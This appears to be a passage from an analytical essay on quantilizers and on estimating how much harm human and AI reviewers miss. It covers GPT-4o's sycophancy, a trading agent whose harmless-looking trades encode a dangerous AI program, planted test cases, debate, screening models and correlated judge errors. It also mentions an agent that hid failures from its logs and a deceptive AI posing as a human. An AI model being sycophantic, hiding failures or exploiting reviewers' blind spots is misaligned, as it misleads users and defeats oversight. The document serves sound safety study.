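In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes an earlier statement by OpenAI that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up records how a user felt about a reply when they read it. OpenAI had also begun using these ratings as an additional reward in training, and believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. User approval also helped the model pass its review.

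The episode is a better example of accumulating harm than of delayed harm, since OpenAI noticed the problem within days. Individual conversations also contained some evidence of the problem, since the testers felt uneasy. OpenAI's account does not measure how much harm users suffered.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for slower effects by using an automated tool to rate how likely each of 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude was to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In one pattern, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and appeared to send it with little or no change. A reviewer who saw one of these drafts would probably find nothing wrong with it. Yet some users who had sent messages drafted by the chatbot later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Sharma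 and colleagues argue that such instances can seem harmless individually but compound when repeated. They could analyze only single conversations, so they could not check whether the effects compounded for any user over months.

### Harmless actions that combine

Taylor's first post on quantilizers has an extreme example of harm from a combination of actions. A trading agent buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and the reference policy chooses between the two at random. Another computer records a 0 each time the agent buys and a 1 each time it sells. After a million trades, the computer runs the record as a program. If the agent sells in exactly the minutes that correspond to 1s in the code of a dangerous AI, the computer will start that AI.

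No single trade is suspicious. The agent makes each one with probability 1, which is twice its probability under the reference policy, so each trade respects the quantilizer's limit for q = 0.5. That would be enough if costs were additive, meaning that the cost of a sequence was the sum of separate costs for each trade. For two trades with costs c′(a₁) and c′(a₂),

E_P[c′(a₁) + c′(a₂)] = E_P[c′(a₁)] + E_P[c′(a₂)] ≤ (E_γ[c′(a₁)] + E_γ[c′(a₂)])/q

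With a million trades, the harm comes from the whole sequence, which the reference policy produces with probability 2^(−1,000,000) and the agent produces with certainty. The agent is therefore 2^1,000,000 times as likely to cause that harm. If costs were assumed to be additive, the same argument would imply that the agent was at most twice as harmful as the reference policy. Taylor adds that quantilizing each trade separately would not lead to this outcome, but the assumption of additive costs would allow an agent that deliberately produced the harmful sequence.

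A milder example in the same post does involve quantilizers. An agent twice names a number between 0 and 1, and its score is the sum of the two. The reference policy picks both numbers at random, and q is 0.125. An agent that quantilizes each choice separately always names two numbers above 0.875, which the reference policy does once in 64 times. If harm occurs exactly when both numbers are that high, the agent is 64 times as harmful as the reference policy. An agent that quantilizes the pair as a single choice picks from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5. An eighth of those pairs have both numbers above 0.875, so this agent is eight times as harmful as the reference policy, which matches the quantilizer bound of 1/q. It also scores less, averaging 1.67 compared with 1.875.

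### Reviewing whole sequences

To restore the guarantee, designers have to treat a whole sequence of actions as one action, both when the agent chooses and when reviewers judge. Taylor's example has only two possible trades, each harmless on its own, so reviewing single trades would never reveal the harm of a sequence.

With q = 0.01 and a target of 0.01, the designers still need 30,000 clean reviews, but each review now covers a million trades, for a total of 30 billion. They can't count one sequence as a million independent samples, because it is a single draw. At one trade a minute, a sequence would take almost two years to carry out, although the designers could simulate it. Even the whole list would look like random buying and selling to a reviewer who didn't know about the other computer.

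If the agent chose each action separately, the designers would need far more reviews. With ten decisions at q = 0.01, separate choices could multiply a joint harm by 100^10, or 10^20. To keep the expected cost below 0.01, the designers would have to review about 3 × 10^22 ten-decision sequences without finding any harm.

But choosing whole sequences makes the agent much less useful. Suppose that each minute one of the two trades gains 1 and the other loses 1, and the agent knows which. If it chooses each trade separately with q = 0.5, it gains 1,000,000 over a million trades. If it chooses from the best 1% of whole sequences, it gains only about 2,700 on average, because nearly every random sequence contains almost as many losses as gains. Taylor asked whether some intermediate assumption about costs could permit separate choices while still ruling out the hidden program, and left the question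 open.

Even a complete conversation is too small a unit for judging harm that builds up across many users, so the designers have to review the whole policy as used by everyone. OpenAI's trial covered many replies but only one new policy. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. Even if all five had been harmless and the next update were drawn from the same distribution, the 95% upper limit on its chance of being harmful would still be 45%. Testing the parts of an update separately doesn't solve this. OpenAI thinks the sycophancy may have come from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

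### Whether these harms are too rare to matter

A defender of quantilizers could reply that an ordinary reference policy would hardly ever cause such harms, and that a quantilizer would make them at most 1/q times as common. In the running example, the designers could ignore a harm if it added much less than 0.0001 to the reference policy's expected cost.

The reply works best for long, precise combinations. A million random trades will practically never encode a dangerous program, and a quantilizer that chooses whole sequences with q = 0.01 makes that outcome at most 100 times as likely. The reply fails if the agent chooses each trade separately, because the multiplier then applies to every trade and the combined effect can cancel out the improbability. It also fails for short patterns. A particular pattern of ten random trades comes up once in 1,024 tries on average, so if the pattern has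 a cost of 1, its expected cost is about ten times the ceiling.

How often a reference policy conceals facts depends on where the policy came from. Programmers often discard error messages for ordinary reasons, but they probably conceal serious failures much less often. If the reference policy is instead a model trained by people who saw only its logs, it may have learned to hide failures routinely, as the agent did in Lang and colleagues' example.

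Flaws that take a specialist to find are fairly common. The expert in the medication study found errors in 17% of the physicians' answers. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians evaluated 888 answers from four chatbots and judged 5% to 13% of each chatbot's answers unsafe. Newer models may do better, and an unsafe answer doesn't always lead to harm, but 5% is still 500 times the one-in-10,000 rate the designers can accept.

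Delayed and accumulated harms may be unlikely in any one conversation. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though the rate could still be well above one in 10,000. Since users tend to approve of such conversations, a proxy utility based on approval might favor them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. If each of them had one conversation a week, a harm that occurred in one conversation in 10,000 would happen 50,000 times a week. Designers who want to limit the total harm therefore have to lower the ceiling on harm per conversation as the number of conversations grows.

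## Improving and correcting human review

If designers know what share of harmful actions reviewers miss and how often they raise false alarms, they can correct for these errors and estimate the number of harmful actions from the number of flags. But when harmful actions are as rare as a quantilizer needs them to be, measuring the error rates accurately enough is much harder than applying the correction. Helping reviewers make fewer errors is often more practical, though they may still consistently miss some kinds of harm.

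### Correcting the flag rate

The running example has so far assumed that reviewers never flag a harmless action. When they do, their flag rate combines real flags and false alarms, as in the earlier formula for the chance of a positive test. Solving that formula for the true rate, meaning the prevalence of harmful actions, gives one that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

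true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Researchers now use the same formula to correct the verdicts of language models that grade other models' answers, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026).

Suppose the reference policy is at the ceiling, with one harmful action in 10,000, and reviewers have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.99. A million draws contain 100 harmful actions, of which reviewers flag 70, and 999,900 harmless ones, of which they flag 9,999. The flag rate is 0.010069, and the formula gives the correct rate of harmful actions, 0.000069/0.69 = 0.0001. But only 70 of the 10,069 flags, about one in 144, mark harmful actions.

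With so few real flags, a small mistake about specificity ruins the estimate:

| Specificity the designers assume | True rate the formula gives |
|---|---|
| 0.989 | −0.0014 |
| 0.990 (correct) | 0.0001 |
| 0.991 | 0.0015 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point makes the estimate either 15 times too high or negative. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the formula gives a negative, and therefore meaningless, prevalence whenever the flag rate is below the false-alarm rate. Even if designers knew both error rates exactly, they would need about 8.4 million reviews to reduce the estimate's typical error to half the ceiling. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero.

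The image-sharing company Pinterest has this problem when it measures the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, in which a language model labels a daily random sample. If one view in 1,000 goes to violating content and the model wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, about half of its flags are false. Pinterest usually publishes the uncorrected figure, but applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct it when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For the quantilizer's designers, that threshold would be one false alarm in 100,000 reviews.

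Having specialists check every flag is more practical. The reviewers in the example flag about 302 actions in 30,000 reviews, few enough for a specialist to study closely. If the specialist rejects every false alarm and confirms 90% of the correct flags, the whole process has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The designers can then go back to counting clean reviews, and they need about 48,000 without a confirmed flag.

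If reviewers flag nothing, the Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct for missed cases, because it gives a true rate of zero or less for any sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports such a case with an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automatic check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human readers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. The designers' upper limit still works with no flags, but only if they know that sensitivity is above zero and roughly what it is.

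The language model that scored these conversations identified many of the defects, writing 114 notes across 220 conversations about orders the agent had confirmed wrongly or carts it had mixed up. The scoring form had categories only for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalization, so 113 of the notes were filed under tone of voice. The check that could block a release did not use the scores. A harm that human reviewers notice could be overlooked in the same way if their form asks whether a trading plan is legal and profitable but has no place to report that it would drain a pension fund.

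### Planting known harmful actions

All of these corrections require knowing the reviewers' sensitivity, which the designers can measure by secretly adding actions they already know to be harmful. If they plant 100 such actions and reviewers flag 70, sensitivity is about 0.7, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.78. A cautious designer would use 0.60 and require 50,000 clean reviews instead of about 43,000. The planted actions have to be sparse because people catch a larger share of targets when targets are common. Even 100 among 50,000 ordinary draws is 20 times the rate of harm at the ceiling, so the measured sensitivity may be somewhat too high.

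Planting harmless actions that closely resemble the harmful ones also measures specificity. In *SEAM*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built pairs of harmful and harmless tasks to test AI agents that operate a computer. In one task, an assistant must book a spa session for a client. According to one page, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. According to another, the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. In the harmless version, the water is 32 °C. A reviewer who flags both tasks is probably suspicious of spa bookings in general and has not noticed the conflict.

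Zhou and colleagues had a language model read the pages of both versions without knowing which was which. It called 126 of 1,200 harmful cases safe and 30 of 1,200 harmless ones harmful. At these error rates, if one action in 10,000 were harmful, the model would raise about 280 false flags for each correct one. In a separate check, the same model looked for faults in the design of the tasks and caught nine of ten that the researchers had planted. With so few planted faults, that result is compatible with a sensitivity anywhere between about 0.6 and 0.98.

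A measured sensitivity holds only for the kinds of harm that the designers planted, in the proportions they chose. Suppose half of the planted plans involve fraud, of which reviewers catch 90%, and half overload an exchange's software, of which they catch 20%. The measured sensitivity is then 55%. If nine-tenths of the harm in the real policy comes from overloading software, the true sensitivity is 27%, and designers who use 55% will stop after about half as many reviews as they need. They can protect themselves against a different mix of these harms by using the lowest figure, 20%, but they still won't know the sensitivity for kinds of harm they did not plant.

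Planted cases also need to be hard enough, because easy ones make reviewers look more reliable than they are. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. Ordinary language models caught nearly all of the first set of errors, and it took several attempts to produce harder ones. Many of the harder errors were deletions, such as removing the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure. On the final set, the best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30.

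Together, the systems caught 93 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. Litvak considers estimating how common each type of error is in real papers by dividing the number caught by the detection rate, so that each error of a type caught 10% of the time would count as ten. He notes that this fails for types that no system can catch. The designers of a quantilizer also divide by sensitivity, so their method fails in the same way for anything their review cannot detect.

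Whoever plants a harmful action must already know that it is harmful, but that person does not have to be a reviewer. For example, an engineer at an exchange could plant a plan that overloads the exchange's software. If every reviewer approved it, the designers would have found a blind spot in the review. Planted cases can therefore expose harms that reviewers do not know about, but only harms that the people planting them do.

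### Estimates from several reviewers

Other methods need no known answers and rely on how far reviewers agree. Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, is the simplest. Suppose one reviewer flags eight harmful plans in a sample, another flags six, and four plans are on both lists. The second reviewer caught half of the first reviewer's eight plans. If the second reviewer also catches half of all the harmful plans, the six flags imply that there are 12:

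estimated total = 8 × 6/4 = 12

The reviewers have found ten plans between them, so the estimate is that both missed two.

Now suppose the sample contains ten more harmful plans whose danger neither reviewer can see. The true total is then 22, but neither reviewer's list changes, so the estimate is still 12.

The method assumes that the reviewers catch plans independently, so the second reviewer is as likely to catch a plan the first one missed as a plan the first one caught. This is true of the original 12 plans, where the second reviewer caught four of the eight that the first one caught and two of the four that the first one missed. When the ten invisible plans are included, the second reviewer caught only two of the 14 that the first one missed, or 14%. The designers can't observe this because they don't know the ten plans exist.

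Weaker dependence also makes the estimate too low. For example, if two reviewers each catch 90% of 50 obvious harms and 10% of 50 subtle ones, each flags 50 harms and their lists share 41. The estimate is then 61 harms, although there are 100.

In a real example from Zhang and colleagues, two people labeled 80 conversations separately. One reported defects in 15 conversations and the other in nine, with eight conversations on both lists. The capture–recapture estimate is 17 conversations with defects, only one more than the 16 they found between them. But both annotators read the same transcripts with the same codebook, so both would have missed any defect that neither the transcript nor the codebook pointed to. The high overlap is therefore weak evidence that they found nearly everything.

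The Dawid–Skene model, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed in 1979, extends the idea to reviewers who also raise false alarms. It starts with a rough probability that each action is harmful, such as the share of reviewers who flagged it. It uses these probabilities to estimate each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, then recalculates the probabilities, giving more weight to reviewers who seem more reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing, which yields estimates of each reviewer's error rates and the prevalence of harm.

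Like capture–recapture, the model assumes independence, in this case between reviewers' errors once the action's true label is fixed. Suppose 10,000 actions include 100 harmful ones that three reviewers each independently catch 70% of the time, and another 100 that none of them can recognize. If the reviewers raise no false alarms, the model would estimate 100 harmful actions and a sensitivity of 0.7, although there are 200 harmful actions and the true sensitivity is 0.35. With three reviewers, the model must estimate seven quantities (three sensitivities, three specificities and the prevalence) from exactly seven independent frequencies, which leaves no data to test the assumption. A fourth reviewer would provide spare data, but actions that nobody flags would still look harmless.

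Extra reviewers are more useful for catching harm than for estimating how much remains. If any of three reviewers can flag an action, each has a sensitivity of 0.42, and their misses are independent, together they catch 80% of harmful actions. A majority vote would catch fewer than one reviewer does alone, as it did with rare cancer cells in the data that Epping and colleagues analyzed. Letting any reviewer raise a flag also roughly triples false alarms, so specialists have about three times as many flags to check, and it does not help catch harms that none of the three can recognize.

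### Written help from AI

The designers can also give reviewers a language model that points out possible problems. Researchers have studied this since at least 2022, when Saunders and colleagues worked on models that criticize their own answers (cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026). In a trial described in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024), a language model highlighted passages for people at Google who decide whether online content breaks the company's rules. The raters' sensitivity and precision (the share of flags that are correct) both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points. Thomas and colleagues warned that such help may also lead raters simply to agree with the model.

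More recent evidence suggests that people can benefit from AI assistance without raising more false alarms. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the legal requirements for a ruling against a debtor who had not responded, some alone and others with an assistant that cited passages in the case documents. Those with the assistant worked faster and made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt, 48% fewer about the debtor's address and 47% fewer about the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing. Precision generally rose, and there was no evidence that sensitivity fell.

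The legal requirements were known in advance and the answers were somewhere in the file, so the assistant reduced the number of times a person overlooked something they would have recognized. It is less clear how much such an assistant would help with a harm that nobody has listed in advance.

Reviews of scientific papers offer some evidence on that. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms that human reviewers and three AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. About 26% of the issues the AI reviewers raised appeared in no human review. The scientists rated 60% of the criticisms from GPT-5.2, the best AI reviewer, as correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% of those from each paper's highest-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers could make at most five points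 per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine, so the humans may have included more minor remarks.

The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the highest-rated human. Kim and colleagues attribute most of these to the AI reviewers misunderstanding a subfield's methods, losing track of long documents and exaggerating minor faults. A human reviewer who can't tell which of the model's criticisms are wrong may waste time on them or come to distrust the rest.

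In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel checked the flags that AI reviewers raised on papers without planted errors. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags were clearly false. Flags about mathematics were false much more often. For the leading models, the rate was 30% in astrophysics papers and 67% in machine-learning papers. The low overall rate would not carry over to a safe reference policy, because almost every scientific paper has some real weakness and a critic who always finds something is often right. A critic who objected to every trading plan from a safe policy would be wrong about 9,999 times in 10,000.

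### Debate between models

A single model that argues for one conclusion can mislead a reviewer who has no way to check its argument. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers. Those advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the judges became less accurate. Debate is meant to prevent this by having a second model argue the other side. For a reference policy, one model would argue that an action is harmful, the other would argue that it is not, and a human reviewer would decide.

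*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. Non-experts chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three short arguments, and then chose again. In a comparison condition, they instead questioned a single adviser who argued for one of the statements. The five experiments with people covered 507 decisions in total.

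| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group with weighted votes, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate were statistically significant, but the debate and single-adviser conditions are hard to compare. Judges in the debate condition started below 50% accuracy and would have risen to about 50% by ignoring their beliefs and guessing, whereas judges with a single adviser started at about 50% and would have gained nothing by guessing. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6% to 58.4%, could easily be chance.

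An earlier experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that debate helped people. When they judged factual claims about COVID-19, debate improved their accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. The evidence that debate helps people is fairly consistent, though the improvements are modest.

Replacing the human judges with models gave mixed results. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. When several similar model judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

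Debate has some chance of exposing a reviewer's blind spot, because debaters can point out a danger the reviewer did not know existed. But the debaters have to know about the danger. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate did not reliably beat answering directly when judges and debaters had the same information. In other work they cite, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also cite a theoretical argument that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting judges' systematic errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a comparison of four kinds of oversight in which debate did best for a given gap in ability, though every kind became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

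Debate is a poor way to review a whole sample because it would raise too many false alarms. Nearly all the actions are harmless, so the model arguing that an action is harmful would nearly always be wrong. If reviewers were right 57.6% of the time, as the individual judges were, they would flag about 12,700 of 30,000 harmless actions. Trading plans may be easier to judge than obscure science, but the designers would do better to use debate only for actions that somebody has already flagged, or for the few hundred that the quantilizer is likely to select.

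### Models that screen actions for people

Models can review far more actions than people can, so the designers could have a model read every action and pass only the suspicious ones to people. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, tested this approach on a rare harm. Annotators labeled 540,000 tweets from a single day, of which 0.29% were hateful on average across languages. No model could flag most of the hateful tweets without flagging many harmless ones. But the models ranked tweets fairly well, and about half of the hateful ones were in the 3.2% with the highest scores.

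People who read only that 3.2% would find hateful tweets about 16 times as often as in a random sample, but they would never see the other half of the hateful tweets. Similarly, when beginners do the screening, specialists never see the errors that the beginners miss. Screening therefore helps designers discover harm more than it helps them show that harm is rare.

A screen can still save some work if the designers know its sensitivity. In the Google trial, Thomas and colleagues' model could settle 41.5% of a review queue automatically while sending 95.1% of the violating content to human reviewers. If those reviewers had a sensitivity of 0.7, the overall sensitivity would be about 0.67. The designers would have to draw about 45,000 actions, but people would read only about 26,400 of them, compared with 43,000 without the screen. This saving depends on the 95.1% figure, which Thomas and colleagues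 measured against human raters' decisions, so any harm the raters missed would not have lowered it.

It is safer to keep sending people some of the actions that the model passes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the main food-aid program in the United States and compares AI screening alone with AI screening plus ordinary review. When the share of detectable errors that the AI flagged was raised from 60% to 100%, the number of jurisdictions that met the error target rose from 17 to 21 with AI screening alone and from 25 to 27 with the combination. The combination did better and depended less on the AI because ordinary review could find errors in cases the AI had not flagged. Pinterest's system similarly gives every item some chance of selection. Like the method that Wei and colleagues tested, it samples high-risk content more heavily, which made violating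 items 6 to 11 times as common in the samples.

### Errors that models share

Since a model costs so little to run, the designers might think of using ten and trusting them when they agree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much such agreement is worth. They had ten model judges, built from five small open models with two styles of instruction, choose the better of two answers in more than 1,000 cases with trusted labels. If the average correlation between the errors of n judges is r, the judges carry roughly as much evidence as

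n/(1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. At that correlation, even 1,000 judges would be worth fewer than five.

More capable models shared more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing stronger and weaker models provided more independent evidence, but the mixture's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models.

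Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Using a different type of model may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that language models and models built specifically for making decisions tend to make mistakes in the same places.

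AI reviewers also raise the same criticisms as one another more often than human reviewers do. In Kim and colleagues' study, the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. If designers applied capture–recapture to the AI reviewers, the larger overlap would lower the estimate of how many problems remained, even if the models had just flagged the same things. Litvak found that running one model three times on the same paper caught no additional errors, whereas combining different models raised the total from 71 to 91.

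Correlated errors are a particular concern when the reference policy is a language model. If its trading plan is harmful because it does not account for a market risk, a similar model reviewing the plan may miss the same risk. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify the errors the judges share. Those examples would have to come from people, who would mislabel any harm they also missed.

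### Random misses and blind spots

Reviewers miss some harms at random and would have caught them on another day or with more time, but they miss others every time. The methods differ in which kind of miss they address.

| Method | Effect on random misses | Can it reveal a blind spot? |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | Adjusts the estimate for them | No |
| Capture–recapture and Dawid–Skene | Estimate how many remain | No |
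| More reviewers with the same knowledge | Catch some of them | No |
| Planted cases | Measure how common they are | Yes, if the person planting them knows of the harm |
| AI critiques and debate | Catch some of them | Yes, if a model knows of the harm and the reviewer believes it |
| AI screening | Saves time for closer review, but adds the model's own misses | Yes, if the model flags the harm and a reviewer investigates |
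| Reviewers with different knowledge | Catch some of them | Yes, for harms within their knowledge |

Every method that can reveal a blind spot brings in knowledge that the reviewers lacked, which may come from a specialist, a model or records of what similar actions led to. Designers who have money for more reviews should therefore spend some of it on people and models that differ from their current reviewers, even if each is less accurate on familiar harms.

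When one of these methods exposes a blind spot, the designers can have the actions they already sampled reviewed again. In the earlier example, 100,000 clean reviews included about 50 actions from a blind spot with a prevalence of 0.0005. If reviewers who now know what to look for catch 70% of such actions, a second review would flag about 35. Dividing by 0.7 gives about 50 harmful actions, so the designers learn that the policy exceeds its ceiling fivefold. The second review requires no new draws from γ, but it doesn't show how many other blind spots remain.

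## Trusting where the actions come from

If the reference policy consists of things people already do, such as the trades ordinary traders make, designers might accept the cost ceiling without judging each action, because people have lived with those actions for years.

### Teachers and track records

Carey calls human demonstrations k-adequate if they meet the earlier condition on I(a), the part of an action's value that the written score leaves out:

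E_γ[I(a)] ≥ −k

Carey expects good teachers to demonstrate whatever their instructions omit. For example, a trader worth copying will rarely crash the market, even if they forget to penalize crashes in the score.

The argument works for harms that teachers know about and avoid by habit, but it is much weaker for harms they don't know about. Traders who have no idea that a certain kind of order overloads the exchange's software will leave that harm out of the score and also place such orders whenever they look profitable.

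A stronger version of the argument relies on what happened after the actions were taken, so the teachers don't need to know anything. Reviewers have to predict harm, but people have already lived with the results of past actions. Suppose traders have made about five billion trades, a million a day for 20 years. In the earlier example, reviewers missed every instance of a harm that occurred in one action in 2,000. At that rate, it would have occurred 2.5 million times in this market, and somebody would probably have noticed, even if nobody could have foreseen it. Designers wouldn't need to know which trades were responsible, since the average harm per trade is the total harm divided by the number of trades. That total would also include delayed harms that have since appeared, and harms from combinations of trades.

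Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about the most extreme harm, human extinction, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A model that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of anyone. One of the six counterarguments they rebut is that a model might learn to pursue a goal optimally because that is simpler to describe than pursuing it as a human would. They reply that the model has to fit all its training data, and that a model which planned like a human in most situations but optimally in a few would be needlessly complicated.

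One weakness of their argument is that no human has ever had the opportunity to take total control, so we can learn little from history about what people would do with it. Unless people have had plenty of chances to do something, its absence from the record isn't good evidence that they wouldn't do it.

### What a record leaves out

Rare disasters may be missing from a record because it is too short. Even a record of five billion trades over 20 years can be too short, because trades made in the same year share the same market conditions. If crashes depend on conditions that change from year to year, the record provides only about 20 independent draws. Even if it contains no crash, the 95% upper limit on the chance of one is 14% a year. A crash that happens once in 50 years on average has a 67% chance of being absent from the record. If such a crash has a cost of 10 million, it adds 0.0008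 to the average cost of a trade, which is eight times the ceiling of 0.0001.

The choice of records can make this worse. If designers collect trades only from firms that are still in business, they leave out the traders whose losses closed their firms.

Designers also can't work out how much harm an activity does from the fact that people tolerate it. At the ceiling, five billion trades would do total harm of 500,000, but the market might have survived just as well with a total of 50,000 or 5,000,000. To find the actual total, somebody has to add up the harm, which requires a baseline and a severity scale, just as individual reviews do. They also have to trace the harm to trading. If trading lost pensioners money but everyone attributed the loss to another cause, the total would omit it.

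People also tend to judge an activity by its net effect, whereas the ceiling concerns gross harm. Their tolerance may depend on harm staying about as common as it is now. For example, an exchange that can investigate ten suspicious trades a week might not be able to investigate a thousand.

A track record therefore helps most against frequent harms with visible effects, including some that reviewers would miss. It protects much less against rare disasters and harms that nobody has traced to their source.

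### Carey's experiments with human players

Carey's experiments with quantilizers, mentioned earlier, used recordings of people attempting three tasks.

| Task | Recorded attempts by people | Score given to the agent | True measure | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car was | How quickly it reached the finish | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
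| Hopper, a simulated robot | 3,835 | How far it leaned forward | How long it kept going and how far it traveled | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey recorded the Mountain Car attempts by playing the game, and produced the Hopper attempts with a student volunteer. The pinball games came from an existing collection of human play. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the attempts by the agent's score, kept the top fraction q and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey reported results for q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs for each.

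The quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. Larger values of q made little difference in Hopper, and the Mountain Car quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey had expected the Hopper result, because attempts in which people made the robot lean further also tended to score better on the true measure. In Video Pinball, lowering q did not reliably raise even the game score, so the networks may not have captured what distinguished the best games.

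The results support the idea that copying people avoids tricks that people rarely use, but they don't show that a record can establish a cost ceiling. In Video Pinball, the hidden cost depends on a weight for how much the designer dislikes the bumper trick. If players had trapped the ball for 1% of the time, k would be 0.01 with a weight of 1 and 10 with a weight of 1,000, for the same games. Even if some other harmful trick had appeared in none of the 380 games, the 95% upper limit on its frequency would be about 0.8% of games, or 80 times the ceiling in the running example.

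### From people to a model of people

A quantilizer needs a reference policy that can propose actions in new situations, so the designers will usually train a model on the record. The track record belongs to the people, however, and the model may behave differently. If the two distributions differ by at most a share ε of their probability, and no action costs more than C, then

E_model[c] ≤ E_people[c] + ε × C

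If C is 1 and the model matches people on 99.9% of its probability mass, its expected cost could still be 0.001 higher than theirs, which is ten times the ceiling.

Ordinary training does little to remove such differences, because it mainly penalizes a model for giving low probability to things people did. Suppose people never take some harmful action b, and the model gives it a probability of 0.001. The model's average penalty is then only about 0.001 higher than that of a perfect imitation. But if b has the highest proxy utility, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it one time in ten, and one with q = 0.001 takes it every time.

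Prompting moves the model further from the general record. RyanCarey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, suggests treating a language model as a quantilizer whose q equals the probability that a human would write the prompt. That makes q very low and the guarantee very weak. The reason is that

P(a | prompt) ≤ P(a)/P(prompt)

If one text in a billion begins with the prompt, a harmful continuation can be up to a billion times as common after that prompt as in human writing generally. So the designers can't infer much from the fact that most human writing is harmless. They need a record of what people do in the situation the prompt describes.

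The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a designer who asks a model trained on human text to continue a description of how a good person would carry out a task. The model might portray someone who merely thinks of themselves as good. If the designer asks for a good and extremely capable person, the model might portray a biologist whose valuable invention also makes engineered pandemics more likely. The post points out that this danger comes with giving any human more ability, whether or not AI is involved.

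Selecting the best of many samples adds to the risk. The samples might include a better biologist than any now alive, the same biologist on the best day of their life, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a human biologist. Such an AI would fit the prompt, but no record of human behavior covers it. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to roughly the extent that it is more capable, and that the extra sampling takes a lot of computation for what it achieves.

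One commenter replies that quantilizers were meant to be safer than other kinds of agent when the training distribution is in fact safe, not to make generative models safer. This commenter sees an unsafe training distribution as the more important weakness. Another suggests asking for a fairly good biologist and training the model on its own output, so that its standard for "fairly good" gradually rises. But each round would take the model further from the human record. Two rounds that each kept the best tenth could make some actions a hundred times as common as they were at the start.

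### Optimizing near an imitator

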